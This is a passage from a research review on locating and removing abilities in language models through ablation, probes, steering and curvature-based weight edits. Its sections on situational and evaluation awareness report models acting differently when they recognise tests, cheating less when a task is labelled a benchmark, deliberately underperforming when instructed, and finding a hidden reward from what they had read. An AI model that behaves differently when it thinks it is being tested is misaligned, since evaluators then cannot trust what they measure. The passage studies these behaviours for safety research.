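Averaged over all models and localizers, ablating the theory-of-mind units lowered theory-of-mind accuracy by 0.25 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. Ablating the control units lowered it by only 0.06 less. If these figures are log-odds, as is usual for this kind of statistical model, a difference of 0.06 is about 1.5 percentage points for a model that gets half the answers right. The difference was reliable (95% interval 0.02 to 0.11) but far too small to count as removing the ability. It came mainly from three of the eight localizers, two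 based on the stories about beliefs and desires and one on the games.

Jamaa and colleagues would have had trouble detecting an effect this small with 11 language models, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, ablating units supposedly unrelated to the task also hurt performance.

The theory-of-mind units mattered about as much for pragmatics, where the difference from the control units was 0.07. Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that models reuse the same mechanisms for both. Across 48 models, accuracy on theory of mind also correlated with accuracy on pragmatics (r = 0.68), and theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than general language scores did. Grammar and simple inference scores didn't reliably fall after the ablation, but the results were too uncertain to show that these abilities suffered less than pragmatics.

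Ablating theory-of-mind units had a similar effect on entity tracking, which requires a model to follow how things change over the course of a text. This fits Prakash and colleagues' suggestion that lookbacks do more than track beliefs. The effect on analogies was less consistent.

### Forty-six tasks and four domains

Han and colleagues looked for neurons that affect the answer, rather than units that respond differently to two kinds of text. They studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion weights. None of them has parts designed for particular kinds of reasoning, unlike models trained with a social expert.

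The 46 tasks cover four domains, which Han and colleagues based on separate networks in the human brain. Eight tasks test language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Twenty test formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine test physical reasoning, such as judging whether an object floats. The other nine test social reasoning about feelings, goals, beliefs, relationships and norms, but none of these nine is a false-belief task like the Sally story.

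Every question comes in two versions with different answers. For example, if Ali goes to the gym every day, the model should infer that Ali wants to exercise, but if Ali goes to the library, that Ali wants to study. Han and colleagues kept only questions for which the model got both versions right. A model that guesses has a 25% chance of getting both right.

To find the neurons behind each task, they used attribution patching. Ordinary activation patching would have to swap in each neuron's value from the other version separately, which would take far too long with more than a million neurons per model. Attribution patching estimates all the results at once:

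score = (activation in the original − activation in the alternative) × gradient

Here, the gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activation would shift the model's preference between the two answers. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 for the gym and 0.5 for the library, and its gradient is 0.4. Its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron scores zero if it is equally active in both versions or if its activation has no effect on the answer. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the questions in a task and took the top 0.1%, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

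The researchers measured the overlap between two tasks' lists by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When the researchers grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains.

Similar wording explains only part of this. Tasks about people share words such as "feel", and tasks about objects share names of materials. But when Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the meaning of their wording, the groups matched the domains less closely. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which can handle the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the language tasks were separate from the reasoning tasks, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another.

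The overlap between the domains' most important neurons is small but well above chance. Two random lists, each containing 0.1% of the neurons, would share about one in a thousand of their neurons. With an overlap of 3.0%, two lists of equal length share nearly 6% of their neurons, about 60 times as many.

### What happened when they disabled the neurons

In the ablation experiments, Han and colleagues found the important neurons with one task and tested their effect on another. For example, the neurons might come from a task about pride and shame, and in the second task the model reads that Ali has won a competition and has to say how Ali feels. The researchers give those neurons the activations they would have had if Ali had lost. If the model then answers "sad", the neurons matter for both tasks.

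The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when the neurons come from a task in each domain. The test is either another task in the same domain or a task in a different one.

| Domain of the neurons | Drop within the domain | Drop in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 | 44.3 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 10.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
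| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Language neurons were the most selective in Han and colleagues' study, although ablating language units had disabled AlKhamissi and colleagues' models altogether. AlKhamissi and colleagues, however, zeroed units that distinguish sentences from gibberish, whereas Han and colleagues swapped the activations of neurons that distinguish, for example, singular from plural. A model that confuses "this" with "these" can still follow a question about floating objects.

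The ratio for social reasoning is about the same as for physical reasoning, but the drop is half as large. The models answered both versions correctly for about 83% of social questions, so a drop of 7.9 points leaves most of the ability intact.

The evidence for separate social neurons is also statistically weak. In the supplement, Han and colleagues compare the 7.9-point drop with the effect of social neurons on other domains, and with the effect of other domains' neurons on social tasks. Neither difference is significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146), whereas both are significant for each of the other three domains. Neurons from other domains lowered social scores by 3.7 points, nearly half as much as social neurons did. The results point in the expected direction, and with only nine social tasks, the tests could have missed a real difference.

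Replacing more neurons did more damage but was less selective. Han and colleagues tested this on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, averaging over all four domains.

| Neurons replaced | Drop within the domain | Drop in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

To remove an ability completely, an engineer will probably have to target many more neurons than the few most important ones, and the less important neurons are shared with more of what the model should keep. The supplement doesn't break these figures down by domain, so they don't show how severe this trade-off is for social reasoning.

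### Why was the social effect so small?

Redundancy may explain this. If a model has several ways to reach a social judgment, blocking one of them may not matter much. Similarly, many facts survived the deletion of the parts that normally recall them. The supplement allows a partial check, because Han and colleagues also tried other kinds of ablation on Qwen2.5-32B. Giving neurons their values from the alternative question gives the model misleading information, whereas setting them to zero, or to their average activation over many texts, removes information, which is closer to deletion. The table shows the drops within each domain.

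| Domain | Values from the alternative question | Average values | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

When the researchers set the social neurons to zero, accuracy on other social tasks fell by only 1.5 points. In social and physical reasoning, zeroing neurons did about a quarter as much damage as setting them to misleading values, and in formal reasoning it did less than a fifth as much. The models therefore seem to tolerate the loss of a few neurons in any domain, and these figures are not evidence that social reasoning is unusually redundant.

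Alternatively, the social tasks may have little in common. Recognizing that someone feels ashamed may need different knowledge from judging whether it is rude to open another person's parcel. In that case, neurons found with one task would have little effect on the other. Overlap was lower among social tasks (8.6%) than among tasks within any other domain, which supports this explanation. The formal tasks include several near-duplicates, such as the same sums in digits and in words, which probably inflate the 32-point drop.

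Some of the social tasks may also need little reasoning about minds. A model can link winning with joy, or public praise with pride, without working out anyone's point of view. If it stores these links separately, as it seems to do with many facts, the nine tasks test a collection of associations more than a single ability. Disabling the neurons for one association would then leave the others intact.

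But low overlap can't be the whole explanation. The language tasks overlapped by only 9.9%, hardly more than the social ones, yet the average drop among them was more than twice as large. Language tasks may share a few especially influential neurons, which the overlap figure wouldn't show because it counts all shared neurons equally.

The missing part may also be in the attention heads. Han and colleagues scored only feed-forward neurons, and only at the last token before the answer. Much of belief tracking happens earlier in the text and relies on attention. The lookback mechanism uses attention to retrieve what a character believes, and Zhu and colleagues changed false-belief answers by adjusting the outputs of attention heads. Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that performance on theory-of-mind tests depends heavily on queries and keys, even if those weights aren't specifically social.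 But arithmetic needs attention too, and Han and colleagues still found neurons with a large effect on it. Attention therefore explains the gap only if social reasoning relies on it more, and testing that would require scoring attention heads in all four domains.

If the social tasks have little in common, an engineer trying to remove social reasoning from a model might have to find and delete many small abilities, each with its own neurons. If social reasoning depends mainly on attention heads that also track objects and variables, deleting those heads would damage many of the model's other abilities.

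Han and colleagues didn't include a domain for factual recall, so their results can't show whether it is more selective than social reasoning. Their closest task, which they count as language, is to identify the category a list belongs to, such as gems for sapphires. Some of the physical tasks also need stored knowledge, for example that charcoal absorbs light. To compare factual recall with social reasoning, researchers would have to test questions about birthplaces and capital cities with the same procedure as questions about what Ali wants.

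## How does a model represent its own situation?

The engineer who wants a narrow chip-design model also wants it to know nothing about its own situation, such as whether someone is testing it. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, call this knowledge situational awareness and divide it into three parts. A situationally aware model knows how developers train, test and deploy models like it, can recognize which of these stages it is in, and knows that it is such a model. They illustrate the last part with Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia. He might read in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine, but he won't look for the medicine until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt.

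Some of this knowledge is the same in every conversation, such as the model's name, its maker and how its training worked. A model could store these facts the same way it stores the location of the Space Needle. Other facts vary between conversations, such as whether the current one is a test or whether the model can run code. The model has to infer these from the text, much as it infers what Bob believes about the bottle.

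### Facts a model learns about itself

Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from documents how it should behave, and then behave that way. They trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", without any examples of the chatbots' replies. They then asked the model to answer questions as each chatbot. When the training data repeated one sentence per chatbot 300 times, the model did no better than before. When it contained 300 paraphrases of that sentence instead, the model performed the right task 17% of the time, compared with 2% without the training.

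Recalling a description was easier than acting on it. Even the smallest models learned to state what each chatbot does, but larger models were better at acting on the descriptions. Acting on them was also harder when the prompt named only the invented company behind the chatbot Pangolin, because the model then had to combine two documents. The best score on that version was 9%.

In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues gave a model up to 1 point for a positive film review and 10 points for answering in German. The prompt named Pangolin but didn't mention German. A model trained on documents about Pangolin soon found the larger reward and averaged 9.2 points, while a model trained without them never found it and averaged 0.9.

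These models are now old, and later ones have done more with what they read. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which models combined information from invented documents into a strategy. Berglund and colleagues' prompts also told the model which chatbot to be, so it didn't have to work out that the descriptions applied to itself.

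A model can also learn to describe itself without reading a description of itself. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models only to choose risky options, and the models later described themselves as risk-seeking. To find the cause, Wang and colleagues trained a small set of added weights in a single layer of Gemma 3 12B. These weights could have affected each text differently, but they pushed the activations in almost the same direction on every text, even a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Adding one fixed vector to the original model worked just as well. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents risk and that many of its other computations use that representation. A push towards "risk" would then change both what the model chooses and how it describes itself.

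In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended this to models trained to write insecure code or to trick a user into saying a particular word. They changed one layer with a rank-one matrix, which can only add multiples of one vector. ROME makes the same kind of change. The table shows how often the models then described their trained behaviour correctly.

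| Trained behaviour | Rank-one change to one layer | Larger changes to all layers | One added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 85% | 82% | 87% |
| Making the user say "ring" | 66% | 72% | 66% |
| Making the user say "spring" | 56% | 68% | 61% |

The vectors for risky choices and insecure code were nearly at right angles, and removing either direction from the other vector made little difference. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that there is no general direction for self-awareness. In this respect, what a model learns about itself resembles a collection of separate facts.

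However, these experiments show where researchers can write a self-description into a model. As with edited facts, the model may ordinarily store one somewhere else. The models also may not have needed knowledge about themselves to answer correctly. One question was whether the model preferred risk or safety, and a vector that makes "risk" more prominent would produce the right answer even if the model had no record of its own habits.

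### Building a probe for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's representation of whether it is being tested or used for real. Researchers look for it using pairs of prompts that contain the same task but differ in framing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 such pairs. One prompt in each pair has a framing such as "You are talking to a real user", and the other has one such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator".

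Let a(x) be the residual stream at the last token of prompt x, at some layer. For n pairs of a deployment prompt xᵢ⁺ and a test prompt xᵢ⁻, the probe direction is the average difference:

v = (1/n) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

The researchers scale v to length 1 to get v̂, then score any new prompt x by a(x) · v̂. A high score means the prompt looks like real use, and a low score means it looks like a test.

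Suppose the stream has only two coordinates. The first pair gives (3.2, 2) for real use and (3, 0) for a test, and the second gives (−1.2, 3) and (−1, 1). The differences are (0.2, 2) and (−0.2, 2), which average to (0, 2), so v̂ is (0, 1). The differences in the first coordinate, which mostly reflects the topic, cancel out. A new prompt with activations (5, 0.4) therefore scores 0.4, because the first coordinate doesn't affect the score.

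Researchers usually report a probe's performance as AUROC, the chance that it correctly ranks a random test prompt against a random deployment prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. Some of their prompt pairs differed in the answer instead of the framing. For example, both versions asked whether the model was aware of being in an evaluation, but one was followed by "yes" and the other by "no". The best probes, at layers 23 and 24, had an AUROC of up to 0.83, compared with 0.58 for classifying prompts by length and 0.52 for a random direction. In three of four sets of deception tests, one probe also classified most prompts as tests, including every prompt in a set about insider trading. This is a problem for developers,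 who want such tests to look real.

Heidari and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They compared prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, with real users' messages to a chatbot, neither of which they had used to build the probe. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in every model. To measure accuracy, they chose a cut-off using prompts from two other benchmarks and applied it to the MASK prompts and user messages. Accuracy rose and fell with AUROC from layer to layer.

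The exception was Nemotron, the largest model. Its AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance after that, whereas the other five models peaked later. How much later is unclear, because the paper describes their peaks as "middle-to-end" in one appendix and "early-to-middle" in another. When the researchers averaged Nemotron's scores over all tokens instead of using the last one, its middle layers separated the two kinds of prompt, but in the wrong direction, so tests looked like real use. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) has a similar problem. The sign of its probes is hard to interpret because it builds them from answer tokens but applies them to whole prompts. It also finds that the depth of the signal changes with model size.

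Heidari and colleagues tested two Olmo models at four stages of training and found the signal already present after pretraining, before either model had learned to act as an assistant. It became stronger when the developers trained the models on example conversations, and its direction hardly changed after that. Apparently, a model learns much of what tests look like by predicting ordinary text.

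### Does the probe detect tests or their format?

Benchmark questions differ from users' messages in topic, length and style. The matched pairs used to build the probe exclude most of these differences, but the prompts used to check it still contain them. A direction that partly reflects formal wording could therefore do well on that check.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 models to tell tests from real conversations, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.71. The best score fell to 0.62 on a set of prompts in which both tests and real requests could have either a benchmark format or a casual one. Some models that had done well before now did no better than chance, because they had mostly been recognizing the format.

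Nayan and colleagues rewrote prompts from another test so that one model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the model's activations for the original prompts still scored at least 0.98 on the rewritten ones. The activations still contained the information, even though the model no longer used it to answer correctly. This makes it less likely that the probe detects only surface wording, though the rewritten prompts still share their content with the originals.

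### What models say and do about being tested

Heidari and colleagues also checked whether their models mention being tested. They collected 3,000 responses to MASK prompts from each model, and another model rated each response from 0 (no sign of awareness of being tested) to 3 (changing the answer because of that awareness). At least 93.9% of every model's responses scored 0. The probe's score for a prompt correlated only weakly with this rating, below 0.19 at every layer, and for most models a random direction correlated just as strongly.

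With so few responses rated above 0, a strong correlation would have been hard to find. The ratings also depend on the instructions. When the researchers gave the same rater looser instructions, it found signs of awareness in 57% to 67% of responses from the Olmo models at the three stages after pretraining, mainly because it counted remarks about the role the prompt had assigned. The correlation between these ratings and the probe was still weak.

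Steering had a clearer effect. Heidari and colleagues added the probe direction to the residual stream of four models as they generated text, to push them towards the test side. The average rating rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and some settings produced empty responses. Adding the direction can therefore make a model talk about being tested, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction, since a strong enough push towards almost any concept will make a model talk about that concept.

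Nguyen and colleagues tried to undo deliberate underperformance with steering. They told Llama-3.3-70B to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe recovered less than 5% of the loss. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 22%, so part of the recovery probably came just from disrupting the model. Adding a prompt sentence suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83%. Nguyen and colleagues think the model didn't rely on the probed representation to underperform. It had little need to, because the prompt instructed it to do badly.

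In Nayan and colleagues' experiments, steering one layer changed almost nothing, but steering three layers of Llama-3.1-8B at once affected three tasks, while random vectors did not. Steering the model towards "test" raised its compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. Yet when the researchers told 35 models that a grader would assess their responses, compliance fell by an average of 4.8 points. The difference in models may explain some of this contrast, but the contrast also suggests that moving activations along the "test" direction is not the same as convincing a model that it is being tested.

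Evaluation awareness can greatly change how recent models behave. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment using a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark lowered the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but lowered that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

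A model's awareness that it is being tested often goes unstated in its output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to translate activations into text, and found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test without saying so. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's tools linked such a representation to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour. For another model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the effects so far as modest.

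### Can a model report its own internal states?

A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer because its training data included that description. A report counts as introspection only if it depends on the internal state it describes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested for this dependence by changing a model's internal state. Lindsey recorded the model's activations for a word such as "bread", subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the residual stream while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

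At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. An injected "bread" vector might make a model say "bread" without any self-knowledge, so Lindsey counted only responses that reported the injection before naming the word. The injections didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

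The best layer for this test was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In another test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually said the word was unintended, but accepted it as intended if Lindsey had injected the matching concept beforehand. Injection affected this judgment most at an earlier layer, so the two reports probably rely on different mechanisms.

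*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the first kind of report in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. After an injection at layer 37, the feed-forward layer at layer 45 had the largest effect on detection. Replacing its output with the normal average lowered the detection rate from 39% to 24%. Removing whole attention layers made little difference.

The study used a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder to break the feed-forward layers' computations into features. Some features in layer 45 and later, which the study calls gates, promote the answer "no" by default. Hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers each respond weakly to particular kinds of injection, and together they suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "yes". Resetting the most important gates to their normal values cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, but doing the same to the top-ranked earlier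 features had only a modest effect, because so many others remained. Naming the injected concept depended on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

The gates were much weaker before the model's later training. In another model, Olmo 3.1 32B, reliable detection first appeared when developers trained it to prefer some responses over others. That training may also hide the ability. When the researchers removed Gemma's direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3%.

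It is unclear whether any of this is introspection. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated the injection experiments on many models and described the results as "fairly messy". Shiller argues that other factors explain much of the apparent self-access in open models, and that companies with stronger private models have to show that theirs are different. But even if the reports reflect something simpler, the circuit in Gemma is a useful example of a decision that researchers can locate in a few places, though many parts of the model contribute to it.

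### What a readable direction proves

A successful probe shows that information related to the property is available in a simple form at a particular point. As with belief tracking, it doesn't show how many weights put it there. Suppose a prompt scores 4 along the probe direction. One neuron might have added all 4, or 400 neurons might have added 0.01 each. The stream contains only the sum, so the probe reads 4 either way. It would also read 4 if those 400 neurons were essential for arithmetic. A single readable direction therefore doesn't show spread or sharing, and is compatible with any of the invented abilities A, B and C.

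To suppress the direction, researchers subtract the part of the activations that lies along it:

a′ = a − (a · v̂) v̂

The score is now zero, but the weights that produced it are unchanged, so the signal returns when the subtraction stops. An engineer could make the change permanent by altering every matrix that writes to the stream so that none can write along v̂. But the neurons would still detect the same cues and could pass that information on along other directions. When Jiang deleted directions from small networks, a new probe could nearly always recover the information. In Gemma 3 1B, Nayan and colleagues found no single sparse-autoencoder feature that closely matched their probe for evaluation awareness, which also suggests that the signal has many components.

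To recognize a test, a model seems to need both stored associations about what tests look like, which it learns largely from ordinary text, and a procedure for applying them to the cues in the current prompt. A chip-design model needs similar knowledge to tell a specification from a bug report or an exam question. If it uses the same weights for both tasks, removing its ability to recognize tests would make it worse at reading technical documents. No study described here measured how much the weights overlap.

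Suppression may still be enough for someone testing a model. Heidari and colleagues cite 2025 work by Hua and colleagues in which steering made an evaluation-aware model behave more as it would in real use. A tester needs that effect only during the test, whereas the engineer needs a model that can't recover the ability once someone else is running it.

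## Do facts and reasoning use different weights when tested in the same way?

Some earlier experiments on removing facts and social reasoning are hard to compare because they differ in much more than the kind of knowledge they target. Facts seemed easier to remove. When Bandarkar and colleagues switched off about 20 experts, one model lost 48% of its correct answers to factual questions. When Han and colleagues disabled more than a thousand neurons that mattered for one social task, accuracy on other social tasks fell by only 7.9 points. But the 20 experts contain more weights than the neurons do. Bandarkar and colleagues also tested the experts on the same question they had used to select them, whereas Han and colleagues always tested neurons on a different task from the one they had used to find them.

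Results also depend on how researchers disable a component. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that setting activations to zero can do harm unrelated to what a component contributes, because later layers then receive values unlike any in training. A few units also have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and even rounding these units' values can ruin a model. Hanna and colleagues suspect that AlKhamissi and colleagues' "language units" included many of them. That suspicion may go too far, since AlKhamissi and colleagues' score divides by how much a unit's activations vary, so large activations alone would not raise it. But the warning about setting activations to zero still applies.

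### The same ablations can give different verdicts

Even with one model and one set of ablations, the result can depend on how researchers measure the damage. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, showed this with Command A+, a mixture-of-experts model with 218 billion weights. They recorded which experts the router favoured for three languages and three other abilities, and called the top 16 of 128 for each a "family". They pre-registered the test, fixing the six families and what each was supposed to do before they disabled any experts.

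A family counted as selective if disabling it harmed its own ability clearly more than disabling 16 random experts did, and harmed every other ability of the same type (such as another language) at most a third as much as its own. The table gives the harm as a rise in the model's loss. The lenient rule uses only the measured values, while the strict rule also allows for their uncertainty.

| Family | Rise on its own ability | Largest rise on another | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
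|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.43 | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.43 | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.37 | Fail | Fail |
| Maths | 0.37 | 0.08 | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.17 | Fail | Fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | not given | Fail | Fail |

Only the Arabic family was selective on every test that could measure it. Disabling it multiplied the model's perplexity on Arabic by about six. The other results were fragile. Spanish passed the lenient rule by 0.002 and code failed it by 0.009, so a slightly different threshold could have reversed either result. The Spanish result also depended on the test text. The family looked clearly selective on one collection of passages, but on Wikipedia articles the harm to Arabic from disabling it was right at the limit.

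The result for maths depended on the measure. When Salomone and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to correct solutions, the maths family passed the lenient rule. When they had the model solve problems, disabling that family lowered accuracy by 16 points on maths and by 11 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. These tests had only 25 and 80 questions. Disabling the code family sharply raised the loss on the text of programming problems but had no measurable effect on how many the model solved.

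Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates well because it has its own script and vocabulary, whereas maths, code and general reasoning share computations. Social reasoning uses the same words as everything else, so by this logic it should also be hard to separate, but they didn't test social reasoning or factual recall. Their study does show that a paper on facts and one on social reasoning could reach opposite conclusions just because they used different texts, measures or thresholds.

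A fair comparison therefore has to apply the same procedure to both kinds of ability. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, did this for factual recall and language puzzles in Qwen2.5-7B. Disabling the components that favoured recall lowered recall by about 15% and reasoning by 2% or 3%. Disabling those that favoured reasoning had roughly the reverse effect, lowering reasoning by 14%. But the study used only 30 questions of each kind, so a 15% drop is at most four or five questions. When the analysis was repeated on different parts of the data, only three layers consistently favoured reasoning, and two of those were layers 1 and 2, which conflicts with the paper's conclusion that early layers handle recall and deep layers handle reasoning.

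### Ordering weights by curvature

In the most informative study of this kind, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues removed the parts of a model's weights that few texts seem to use. They then tested many abilities to see which got worse after this single edit.

Loss curvature describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Where the loss is sharply curved, a small change does serious harm. Where it is flat, even a large change does little. Wu and colleagues estimated curvature for one weight at a time when they looked for weights that matter for theory of mind. Merullo and colleagues estimated it for patterns of change across a whole weight matrix, with an approximation called K-FAC. For each matrix W they took the following steps:

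1. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens. At each token they recorded the vector a that enters W, and the gradient g, which shows how the loss would respond to a change in the vector that leaves it.
2. They averaged the products of these vectors to get two matrices, A = mean of aaᵀ and G = mean of ggᵀ. A shows which input directions are strong and common, and G shows which output directions affect the loss most.
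3. They found the eigenvectors of each matrix, which are directions at right angles to one another. Call them vⱼ for A and uᵢ for G. Their eigenvalues, μⱼ and λᵢ, measure how strong each direction is.
4. They rewrote W as a sum of components, each of which reads the input along one direction and writes to the output along another:

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

5. They ranked the components by their estimated curvature, λᵢμⱼ. Starting from the top, they kept components until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest by setting Cᵢⱼ to zero.

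Suppose a tiny matrix has λ values of 5 and 1 and μ values of 4 and 1. Its four components have curvatures of 20, 5, 4 and 1, which add up to 30. The first component makes up two-thirds of the total, so the edit keeps it and deletes the other three.

Memorized text can depend on components that are flat on average, even though earlier research found that the loss is sharply curved around a memorized example, meaning that a small change to the right weights makes the model forget it. Each memorized text depends on its own direction, so averaging over many texts hides the sharp curvature. Suppose there are 1,000 texts and two components. One component is used for every text and has a curvature of 2 on each, so its average is 2. The other helps the model recite a single text. Its curvature is 100 on that text and zero on the other 999, so its average is 0.1. Ranking components by average curvature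 therefore roughly ranks them by how many texts depend on them.

The activations supported this. At layer 22 of 32 in OLMo-2 7B, memorized text activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the most curved tenth 26% more strongly than memorized text did.

### What the model kept and lost

Merullo and colleagues edited the matrices in layers 23 to 25 that determine how active each feed-forward neuron is. They chose these layers because editing them best suppressed memorized text without ruining the model. The edit raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept.

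| Type of test | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions, with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions, answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit also reduced recitation of texts that weren't used to tune it. Afterward, the model reproduced only 16% of a set of historical quotations it had memorized, compared with 60% after a rival method that uses examples of memorized passages to learn what to delete.

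TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, gives the cleanest comparison between stored facts and other abilities because it has versions with and without a source text. The edited model kept 83% of its original score when it had to answer from memory and 95% when the prompt included a relevant Wikipedia article. It could still read a question and find the answer in a text, so most of the loss came from recall.

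Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on who runs a company, but changed by only a few points on more common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city. The ranking of these facts is approximate, because it comes from an earlier model with different training data. We would expect this pattern if the model uses the weights behind a rare fact on few texts. But it also means that the edit separates knowledge partly by how often it comes up, regardless of its kind.

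Maths complicates a simple contrast between facts and reasoning. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but it added these up to 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model memorizes such sums or calculates them with precise mechanisms that few other texts need.

### Would social reasoning survive the same edit?

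Merullo and colleagues report no results for Social IQa, a test of common sense about social situations, or for any theory-of-mind test. The closest benchmarks in their appendix involve some understanding of people or language, but none requires the model to track a character's false belief.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro psychology | Exam questions in psychology | 42.7 | 43.7 |
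| Snarks | Recognizing sarcasm | 76.4 | 74.7 |
| Causal judgement | How people judge what caused an event | 60.4 | 56.7 |
| Winogrande | What an ambiguous word refers to | 77.2 | 75.5 |

The model kept between 94% and 102% of its performance on these tests, about the same as for logic. This is weak evidence that social reasoning relies on more widely used weights than closed-book facts do. The edit changed only feed-forward layers, and belief tracking depends heavily on attention, so it might have survived simply because the attention heads were unchanged.

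Wu and colleagues found that changing weights with high curvature on theory-of-mind stories harmed performance on subjects such as logical fallacies more than on global facts and high-school maths. Removing flat components, by contrast, harmed performance on facts and maths and mostly spared logic. In brain-injured patients, opposite losses like these would suggest that the two abilities depend on separate parts of the brain. But the two studies used different models and tests, and the sensitive weights that Wu and colleagues found affect attention and word order. The contrast may therefore be between stored knowledge and the ability to follow a text, with no special role for social reasoning.

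An engineer can't infer from a component's high curvature that many abilities depend on it, because curvature can be high simply because many texts use the component. If a model had a set of weights that did nothing but track people's motives, every novel and most news stories would use them, so they would have high average curvature and survive this edit. Yet someone who located them could delete them without harming the model's ability to design chips. Wide use also didn't make experts indispensable in Command A+. Disabling up to 32 of the experts that the router used most broadly lowered the MMLU-Pro score by only about 11 points.

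### Comparing the smallest sufficient circuits

Ablation shows which parts of a model are needed for a task, but it may miss others that also contribute. Hanna and colleagues instead looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers that can do the task even when the rest of the model isn't working normally. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion weights.

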